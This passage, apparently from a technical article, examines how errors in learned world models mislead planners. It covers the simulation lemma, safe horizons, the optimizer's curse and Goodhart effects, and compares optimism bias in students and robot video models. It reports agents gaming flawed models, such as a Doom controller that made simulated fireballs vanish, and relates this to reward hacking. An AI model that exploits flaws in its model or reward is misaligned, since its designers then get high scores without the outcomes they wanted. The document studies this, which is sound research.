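Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, over all states and actions. For the courier who thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.95 when the truth is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.45. Let $\delta_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward, and suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Then for any policy $\pi$ and state $s$,

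$$\left|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\delta_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\hat V_\pi$ is the value according to the model. An error about the reward costs at most $\delta_R$ on each step, so its effect grows in proportion to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error about the next state can do more damage, because it can misjudge everything that follows. That cost can recur at each step, so the effect grows with the square of the horizon.

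Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula exaggerates. It counts a fresh share $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, so with a $\delta$ of 0.01 it has misplaced all the probability after 100 steps and then keeps going. In fact, only the probability that is still in the right place can go astray. After $t$ steps, the model and the world still agree on at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of it, which is 37% after 100 steps. With accurate rewards, Lobel and Parr's limit is

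$$\left|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The table compares the two limits for a $\delta$ of 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No formula with the same inputs can give a smaller limit, because the error reaches this limit in one simple world. In that world, a state gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The model therefore underestimates how long the rewards will last.

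The lemma bounds how much a single policy's value can differ between two worlds. An agent that plans in the wrong model can lose up to twice that bound, since the model may both underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent chooses. With a horizon of 100 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the limit on this loss is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

Nobody can measure a model's worst error over all states and actions in a large environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version of the lemma that instead uses the model's error on the recorded data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as a planner moves away from the behaviour in that data, even if the model stays the same.

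### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses Lobel and Parr's result to work out how far ahead an agent can plan before a flawed model might seriously misrank its options. The designer first chooses a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The model fails if there are two policies such that it puts one ahead by more than $\varepsilon$ while the other is really better by more than $\varepsilon$. This can't happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

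$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the model puts the wrong policy ahead by more than $\varepsilon$ when the right one is really ahead by more than $\varepsilon$, its errors on the two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so its error on at least one of them is more than $\varepsilon$. The simulation lemma rules this out for horizons up to $H$, where its limit on the error for any policy reaches $\varepsilon$.

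With a tolerance of 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The middle column of the table shows the results.

| Worst-case model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 9% of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

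Cutting the model's error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, allows a horizon only about ten times longer. This is partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as plans get longer. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the most reward the agent could earn over a horizon of 11, but only 1% over a horizon of 101. If a designer accepts reversals of up to 9% at any length, the same gain in accuracy allows a horizon roughly a hundred times longer (last column).

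The first row is the more serious problem for learned models. Because $\delta$ is a worst case, a model that gets one transition completely wrong has a $\delta$ of 1 and a safe horizon of two steps, even if it is perfect everywhere else. Most learned models of anything complicated make at least one such mistake.

Actual reversals can be far smaller than the formula allows. The paper compares pairs of transition models in a world with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one pair, with a $\delta$ of 0.81, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal is 0.66. Another pair has a smaller $\delta$, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35. In a third pair, with a $\delta$ of 0.14, both models rank all the policies in the example identically.

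Some engineers have also found that longer predictions help. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned model and found that longer imagined sequences led to better performance within the range of lengths tested. This may be because a longer sequence is more likely to reach a success that the policy can learn from. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made long predictions workable by using 100 models, where an earlier method used five, and a network design that limits how far each predicted step can move the state. With this design, predictions drift at most in proportion to their length. So a short horizon isn't always the best response to a flawed model, and it leaves out later consequences.

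### The optimizer's curse

A planner with a short horizon can still go wrong by comparing many plans. Suppose plan $i$ has true value $v_i$, and the model's estimate is $v_i$ plus an error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average, this highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best plan, because the best plan's own estimate averages its true value and the highest estimate can't be below it. But the chosen plan can't really be worth more than the best plan. Putting these together,

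$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate of the chosen plan}] \;\ge\; \max_i v_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the chosen plan}]$$

Even when each plan's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan is usually too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

In the simplest case, every plan is worth 0, and the errors in the plans' estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average if there are three plans, about 1.5 if there are 10, 2.5 if there are 100, and 3.2 if there are 1,000. For very large numbers of plans, this average approaches $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of plans. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to learned world models, counting only the part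 of the error that differs between plans.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when one plan is clearly better than the rest, but not by as much as first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the average shortfall is 0.07.

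A planner can be disappointed by a plan's result without having chosen badly. When every plan is worth 0, the planner loses nothing by picking one over another, however wide the search. To find out whether wider search does harm, we have to let the true values vary too.

Suppose the true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of them. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences between plans, so a plan with an estimate of 4 is worth 2 on average.

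| Plans compared | Estimate of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The overestimate grows from 1.1 to 2.3, but the plan also gets better. In this case, a planner should search as widely as its resources allow and not trust the resulting estimate. Halving every estimate would remove the overestimate without changing the choice. As Demski and Garrabrant note, this kind of correction adds no information, so it doesn't necessarily lead to a better result.

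### When wider search stops helping

That reassuring result depends on the errors being similar for every plan. Suppose the courier knows that the tunnel takes 15 minutes but has never tried the back streets, which all really take 16. The error in the courier's estimate for each back street has a standard deviation of one minute. With one back street, the courier wrongly prefers it to the tunnel 16% of the time. With ten, the courier chooses a back street 82% of the time, and with a hundred, almost always. Wider search makes the outcome worse here, even though every estimate is unbiased and no error is extreme.

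*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a similar case. The true values of the options follow a normal distribution. The evaluator misjudges only options worth between −1 and 1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, so it judges every option worth more than 1 perfectly. The very highest estimates still nearly all belong to options in the middle range that were greatly overestimated, so a thorough enough search ends up with an option worth no more than 1.

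Very large errors can remove the benefit of searching, even when errors are independent of true values. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, options with ever higher estimates end up no better on average than options picked at random. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising as estimates rise.

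Suppose a model overrates one plan in a thousand by a huge amount and rates the rest exactly right. The size of the error varies among the overrated plans and is unrelated to how good they are. True values again follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a badly overrated plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
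| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The search is worthwhile up to about a hundred plans. Beyond that, it mostly finds the model's rare mistakes, which checking the model on a hundred random plans would probably not reveal.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where further selection is useless from those where it does harm. It examines the correlation between estimated and true value among the top-rated options. With normal errors, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. With errors that follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the true values, it can turn negative, so that higher-rated options tend to be worse. By the paper's rough rule for thick tails, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99,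 and selecting the top 1% safely requires an overall correlation of 0.99995.

There is little direct evidence on whether the errors of learned models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, networks that score text by how much people are expected to like it. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normal, and none clearly showed heavy tails. But in earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues had found that pushing such scores higher eventually made the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depend on the quality of the text. The errors of world models similarly depend on the action, and tend to be larger for actions unlike those in the training data.

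### Every imperfect model misranks something

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a more general result that holds for any distribution of errors. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that almost any two models that differ are exploitable, including a learned model and the real world. There are three conditions. Under each model, some policies must be better than others. The two models must not rank all policies identically. And the set of policies must include every small adjustment to the action probabilities of at least one policy in it.

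We can picture policies as places on a hillside, where height represents value. Each model has its own hillside. If the steepest ways up on two hillsides point in different directions at any place, some direction from there leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. A short walk in that direction starts and ends at two policies that the models rank oppositely. Such a pair exists unless the steepest directions match everywhere. The paper proves that if they do match, the models rank all policies identically, which the second condition rules out.

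Suppose the courier has two rivers to cross, each with a bridge and a 15-minute tunnel. The first bridge is open with probability 0.9 and saves 3 minutes on average compared with its tunnel. The second is open with probability 0.85 and saves 2 minutes on average. The courier's model has the correct probability for the first bridge but 0.8 for the second, so the second bridge seems to save only 1 minute.

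| Policy | Minutes saved in reality | Minutes saved according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge on 40% of trips, second on 80% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| First bridge on 60% of trips, second on 40% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Both bridges on every trip | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The model ranks the first two policies in the wrong order, so it is exploitable by the paper's definition. But the reversal is only 12 seconds each way, and the courier will never encounter it, because the best policy is to take both bridges every time and the model also ranks that policy best.

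The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner will encounter it. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, which is why it adds the tolerance $\varepsilon$. It also proves that reversals exist even among policies that are all close to the best one, so competence alone can't entirely protect an agent from them. Among those policies, though, the performance lost to a reversal can be no larger than the small differences between them.

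The result is closely related to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, two reward functions almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The new theorem covers both results because its proof depends only on the two rankings of policies, not on why they differ. The paper also proves that for any pair of policies that a wrong transition model misranks, some wrong reward function misranks the same pair in the true environment. The converse is false when rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state. A wrong reward can then reverse the ranking, but a wrong transition model can't, because where the agent ends up makes no difference.

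### An agent that cheated in its own model

An early experiment in David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same title) showed that learning agents do find such flaws. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The player tries to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps, or about a minute.

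Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. They trained one network to compress the game's images and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation by repeatedly trying variations of the controller and favouring those that survived longest.

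In early runs, the controller found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting in some rounds. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that such tricks were easier to find because the controller could also read the predicting network's internal state.

They then varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness the imitation contains, and tested each trained controller in both the imitation and the real game. A controller that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

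| Temperature | Average survival in the imitation | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The top row mainly shows a bad model, though people often cite it as an example of model exploitation. At that temperature, the imitation monsters never shot, whatever the player did, so any controller would have earned a near-perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because they depended on the controller making particular moves. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the imitation, because the added randomness made the imitation harder.

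The learned model was also weak at predicting what happens when a player moves with a purpose, because it was trained only on random play.

### What extra search does to current planners

Planners that use more recent models have the same problem on some tasks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method, a common way to search for plans. The method generates 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 more that resemble those 30, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

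On one task, an agent had to go through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted throughout that the plans were getting better. On two other tasks, the success rate fell by only three or four percentage points.

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 13 combinations of model, task and search method. They measured the share of problems that a planner solved at some point in its search but failed with its final plan. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six, including two where it was zero. The agents carried out their plans without replanning, so they could not correct themselves along the way.

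On the door task, the model's predicted results distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a robot arm task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicted. The door task failures occurred because some position labels in the training data didn't match the images, and the search found plans that exploited the mismatch. Retraining the model on corrected labels raised success to 82%.

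*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that makes small adjustments to one plan instead of comparing random plans. Up to 90 rounds of adjustment mainly improved the predicted result, not the real one. An adjustment can raise a plan's score either by improving the plan or by causing the model to overestimate it more, and the planner cannot distinguish between the two.

Wider search helps when the model is good enough. Jia and colleagues examined failed plans by checking how the model scored a solution known to work. If the known solution scored higher than every plan the planner had tried, the planner had not searched enough. If one of the planner's bad plans scored at least as high, the model's scoring was at fault. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, 17 of 20 failures with one model were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known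 solution never scored higher than every plan tried.

On Metaworld, the planner's errors came from the model's predictions rather than from how the planner compared outcomes with the goal. When the researchers applied the planner's scoring method to the real outcomes, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they applied it to the model's predictions of those outcomes, it scored 0.54. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only on tasks where most failures came from too little search.

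On Metaworld, the planner solved more tasks without its model. Jia and colleagues averaged the actions from the 30 demonstrations that best matched each situation and carried out the result, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. When they used the model to choose among demonstrations instead, the planner solved at most 87. The kind of failure depended on the model as well as the task. When the researchers stored the block-pushing models at lower numerical precision and changed nothing else, most of the failures became scoring failures.

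## Do people and learned models both expect too much success?

Selection makes a planner's chosen plan look too good even when the model's errors favour no particular plan. Some predictions also overestimate success before any plan is selected, which is called optimism bias. People often expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, and several learned models predict success for robot actions that fail.

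### Predicting one's own finishing time

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is people's confidence that their project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it in university students. The averages in the table leave out tasks that the students had not finished when the researchers stopped checking.

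| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork the student chose | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks the student chose, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by then. In the study of schoolwork, students were on average 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but only half that percentage did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to look good.

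How students chose their tasks may explain part of the gap in the middle two rows. They picked tasks they intended to finish within a week, which favours tasks whose length they had underestimated. But they didn't choose the computer assignment, and every student in the thesis course had a thesis to submit.

The predictions were still informative. For the theses, predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer usually did. Adding three weeks to every prediction would have removed nearly all of the average error without changing their order.

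### Imagining the plan and ignoring the record

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people are too optimistic because they imagine how they will carry out a task instead of asking how long similar tasks took. To test this, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 3% about problems that might come up, and 1% about past problems. Most students could remember an earlier delay when asked, but they tended to give more temporary and specific reasons for their own delays than for their friends'.

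People may leave out a lot when they think aloud. In the experiment with the computer assignment, only 4% of students mentioned the deadline in their written thoughts, yet students given two weeks predicted 7.9 days on average, while those given one week predicted 3.9.

That experiment also tested a remedy on 123 students. One group simply predicted when they would finish an assignment. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out what date it implied for the new assignment and described how they might finish on that date.

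| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past assignments barely helped. Linking them to the new one removed the bias on average but didn't make the predictions more accurate, because some students became too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that imagining a slower scenario might have had the same effect without any reference to the past.

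The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends predicting entirely from similar past projects. In this experiment, that advice would have made the average forecast worse. The students remembered typically finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week one. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days, which was much closer to their own predictions. Forecasting from past cases needs accurate records of comparable tasks, and these students had only their memories of other coursework.

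People don't always make the same mistake when predicting how long others will take. Other students expected those in the first group to take 8.5 days, which was too long. Even observers who saw the person's plans but not their past record expected 8.0 days, so reading a plan for success is not enough to make someone optimistic about it.

### Lies, hopes and low bids

People other than students show the bias too. *Backward planning*, which tests whether people predict better when they plan backward from the goal, cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. The best-known example among large projects is the Sydney Opera House. In 1957, its planners expected it to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

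That is an extreme case, but in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build them were systematically too low. They concluded that the best explanation was lying, or "strategic misrepresentation". A promoter who wants approval has a reason to give a low figure.

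Part of their argument is that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, but cost estimates had not improved in eighty years. An article in Access Magazine (2016) replies that forecasters can be sincere, because once they are convinced that a project is good, they unconsciously arrive at figures that justify it. The students' behaviour also weakens the argument about learning, since they kept making optimistic predictions despite having little to gain from deceiving anyone. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished 68% of their past projects later than expected.

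Flyvbjerg (2022) considers both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, and proposes better incentives and planning methods. A better method can help a sincere forecaster, but it won't stop someone who wants a low estimate. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) quotes an account that puts more weight on psychology. In this account, planners know about bad weather, difficult ground and design changes, but underestimate their effects and expect too much from precautions.

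Projects can also go over budget without lies or optimism. Suppose ten firms bid for a project that will cost $100 million. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The lowest bid will average about $85 million, and the client will probably choose it. This is the optimizer's curse again. It can't explain the students' errors on the computer assignment, since each student made one prediction about a task they had to do. For public works, all three explanations may apply. Comparing estimates with final costs can't show how much each contributes if the data cover only the bids and projects that won.

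### Robot models that predict success

Many robot world models take an image of a scene and a series of arm movements and generate a video of what should happen next. Engineers use these models to test robot policies and choose actions, so the videos need to show failure when the movements would fail.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' predictions with recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the recorded attempts failed. In one, the gripper missed a piece of fruit, but a model showed the gripper holding it. The models were generally better at predicting the arm than the object. Over the first 30 seconds on one robot, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45 for the object's.

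Not all the errors were false predictions of success. In another case, the real robot closed every drawer, but the model predicted that one would be left open. WorldOracle's scores count any wrong outcome as an error, so they don't show how often models wrongly predict success.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured optimism directly. It altered successful movements so that the task should fail, for example by making the robot grip too weakly or let go too early, and counted how often each model still showed success. The share ranged from 51% to 87% across six model versions that take arm movements as input, and from 13% to 69% across six that take written instructions. The version with the lowest share, 13%, completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so it may sometimes have shown failure because it was bad at showing success.

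Yang and colleagues inferred from the physics of each task that the altered movements would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested similar alterations, from mild to severe, in a simulator. In their main test set, 71% of the altered attempts still succeeded. Some of the predictions that seemed optimistic in MiraBench may therefore have been correct, although MiraBench's alterations may have been more severe.

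In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside seven world models and compared the results with those from a standard simulator. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply between the two scenes, then measured the rates again with new runs. The models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, a policy always succeeded when a bottle was turned 60 degrees and never when it was turned 80. Four models predicted a higher success rate at 80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

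A model can also understate a change in success rate by predicting failure everywhere. On a book-placing task, three models predicted 0% success at two angles where the real rates were 100% and 70%. More generally, predictions across these benchmarks depend too little on the details that decide the outcome, which often makes the models too optimistic.

### Learning from successful demonstrations

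Yang and colleagues suggest that robot models predict success too often because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. They describe a model's prediction as the product of two factors:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, action}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene, action})$$

The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is the adjustment for the particular action. Suppose 99 of every 100 demonstrations succeed, so the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of success. If it has learned that a weak grip divides those odds by 20, they are still about 5 to 1. The model then predicts success even though it has partly accounted for the grip.

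Yang and colleagues' own evidence for this cause is mixed. After a small version of the DreamDojo model was trained further on successful demonstrations, its optimism rose from 51% to 77%. But it also went from completing 14% of ordinary tasks to 92%, so it may have shown more failures before because it could rarely show success. A larger version's optimism stayed at 87%.

Xu and colleagues identify a more specific problem with the data, which arises when each scene $x$ appears with only one action, $\pi(x)$. For any model $f(x, a)$ that uses the action, the model $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ ignores it and makes the same predictions for every recorded case. If every recording of a cup shows a firm grip followed by a lifted cup, a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting that cups always get lifted. This proves that such a model can fit the data, but it doesn't prove that training produces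 one.

If this is the problem, a model should learn more from seeing different actions in the same situation than from unrelated failures. Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, creates such examples by changing a successful demonstration from some point onward and carrying out the new movements. It then trains the model on the result, whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

They compared 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with 140 failures from a robot policy's ordinary attempts, using the same number of training steps and the same successful examples. The model scores each action from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to succeed. Successful actions scored on average 0.014 higher than failing ones after training on ordinary failures, and 0.124 higher after training on altered demonstrations. The larger gap supports the explanation, but the test also used altered demonstrations, which favoured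 the second training set. The two sets also differed in how and when the robot failed.

### Lower optimism and better discrimination

Xu and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. By that measure, a model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 failures held out from CureWM's added training data. Four models trained with CureWM did so for between 30% and 43%. A model that always predicts failure would reduce this share to zero, so the drop doesn't prove that the models got better at recognising failure.

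A better test also includes successful actions. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The tasks come from two parts of LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The CureWM figures are for the main trained model.

| Tasks | Training | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Success ranked above failure |
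|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Standard data | 80% | 31% | 0.50 |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30% | 38% | 0.74 |
| LIBERO-10 | Standard data | 2.5% | 99% | 0.48 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 99% | 0.49 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model got better at distinguishing success from failure, although it also rejected more successful actions. On LIBERO-10, it was rarely optimistic, but only because it predicted failure for almost everything. CureWM's added training data contained no altered demonstrations from those tasks.

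CureWM also helped a real robot arm's model predict failed attempts to move a cup. By an automatic measure, the number of failed attempts that the model predicted as successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. That measure seems to exaggerate optimism, since for 15 of the failures it counted six of the CureWM model's predictions as successes, while the majority of three human raters counted none.

These gains in prediction have not yet led to better control. In a simulated kitchen, training a model on altered grasps slightly improved its detection of failures, but reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Using the predictions to choose the best of several actions did not clearly help either.

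### A shared outcome with different causes

Both the students and the robot models relied heavily on examples or images of success. But the students had relevant failures in memory and made little use of them, whereas the robot models had seen few failures. Repeating the failures already in the standard data more often reduced the models' optimism only from 80% to 78%.

The errors also differ in form. The students were too optimistic but had a good idea of which theses would take longer, while the standard model on LIBERO-Goal couldn't tell successful actions from failing ones. A constant correction would fix much of the students' error but wouldn't help the model, which needs to learn how the action affects the outcome.

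People also have a personal stake in their plans. The students explained away their own delays, while observers with no stake were too pessimistic. A video model has no such stake, so the causes of excess optimism seem mostly different in people and models, although none of these studies tested both on the same task.

### Why a planner suffers more from errors that favour success

Suppose a planner has 100 plans, half of which would work, and its model predicts the wrong outcome for 20 of them. The planner picks at random from the plans that the model predicts will succeed.

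| Which plans the model misjudges | Working plans accepted | Failing plans accepted | Chance that the chosen plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working and 10 failing | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 failing | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 20 working | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Wrongly rejecting a plan only leaves the planner with fewer options, but if it wrongly accepts a plan that will fail, it may carry that plan out.

This difference nearly disappears when few plans work. Suppose only 10 of the 100 would work. If the model's predictions are wrong for 20% of the plans that would work and 20% of those that would fail, the chosen plan works 31% of the time. If all 20 errors are instead failing plans predicted to work, it works 33% of the time. But random errors are easier to remove. Taking the majority of five predictions with independent errors would raise the 31% to 64%, while doing so with five predictions that share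 the same bias would leave the 33% unchanged.

A bias that raises every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking of plans, but it can change whether an agent acts. For example, a robot should ask for help when its chance of success is below 50%. If its model adds 20 percentage points to every estimate, the robot will go ahead when its true chance is 35%.

Optimism has one advantage for an agent that learns from experience. An optimist acts and can discover the mistake, unlike the courier who never tries the bridge. This helps only if the agent survives the failure and learns from it. But the students often treated their delays as exceptions, and Yang and colleagues note that robot datasets often leave out failed attempts.

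## What can a planner do about errors it cannot remove?

A planner often has to act in situations that its data barely cover, so it can't use similar past cases to correct its forecasts. Engineers have several defences. Some limit how far ahead the agent relies on its model, and others steer it away from plans for which the model had little training data.

### Looking again after every action

Replanning keeps prediction errors from building up. The robot whose 1 cm errors could grow to 1.9 m over 20 steps can avoid this by checking its position and replanning after every step. Each new plan then starts from the robot's actual position, so the prediction for the next step is off by at most 1 cm.

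The main drawback of replanning is the computation it takes. *LePlanner* (2026) notes that most planners that use learned world models search for a plan at the moment of decision. Every replan therefore repeats the search. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners on three simulated tasks. The strongest existing planner ran its world model 9,000 times per decision, while the paper's own planner, which learns how to improve a plan, did at least as well with nine runs.

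Other systems replan less often. According to *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), the recent system DINO-WM carries out the first few actions of each plan before planning again, while another, LeWorldModel, carries out all five steps. The paper also points out that control theorists usually guarantee a replanning controller's performance by assuming a limit on the model's error, but that no such limit is available for a learned model.

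Replanning corrects the agent's idea of where it is, but each new plan still comes from the same model. Pandya's block-pushing agent planned 12 steps ahead, took one action and planned again. Its better-trained model predicted that the chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but they made 1.2 when Pandya ran them in the simulator. The agent still covered 78% of the target, perhaps because it never had to carry out a whole plan. Scoring the plans with the simulator instead of the model raised coverage by 12 percentage points, so replanning had not made up for the model's errors.

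Replanning also comes too late for some mistakes. A courier who finds the bridge closed can turn back but can't recover the lost time, and a robot that has dropped and broken a glass can't restore it by replanning.

### Imagining only a few steps

An agent can also learn a policy from imagined experience, and its designers can keep each imagined sequence, or rollout, short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each rollout from a state the agent has actually visited. The model predicts a few steps from there, and the agent trains on the results. Many short rollouts from different points can cover a long task without any one prediction spanning all of it.

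With this method, a simulated four-legged robot learned as much from 300,000 real steps as it did from 3 million with a leading model-free method. On a one-legged hopping robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

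Janner and colleagues' first formula for the risk implied that the agent should not use the model at all. It assumed that the model's error would grow quickly as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. They measured this growth and found that it slowed as the model got more data. When they put the measured rate into the formula, it supported using short rollouts if the model was accurate enough.

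A short rollout has a less obvious weakness. The agent still cares about what happens after the rollout ends, so it has to estimate the value of the last imagined state. For a rollout of $H$ steps,

$$\hat V(s_0) = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. A short rollout therefore relies less on the transition model but more on the value estimate, which can also be wrong.

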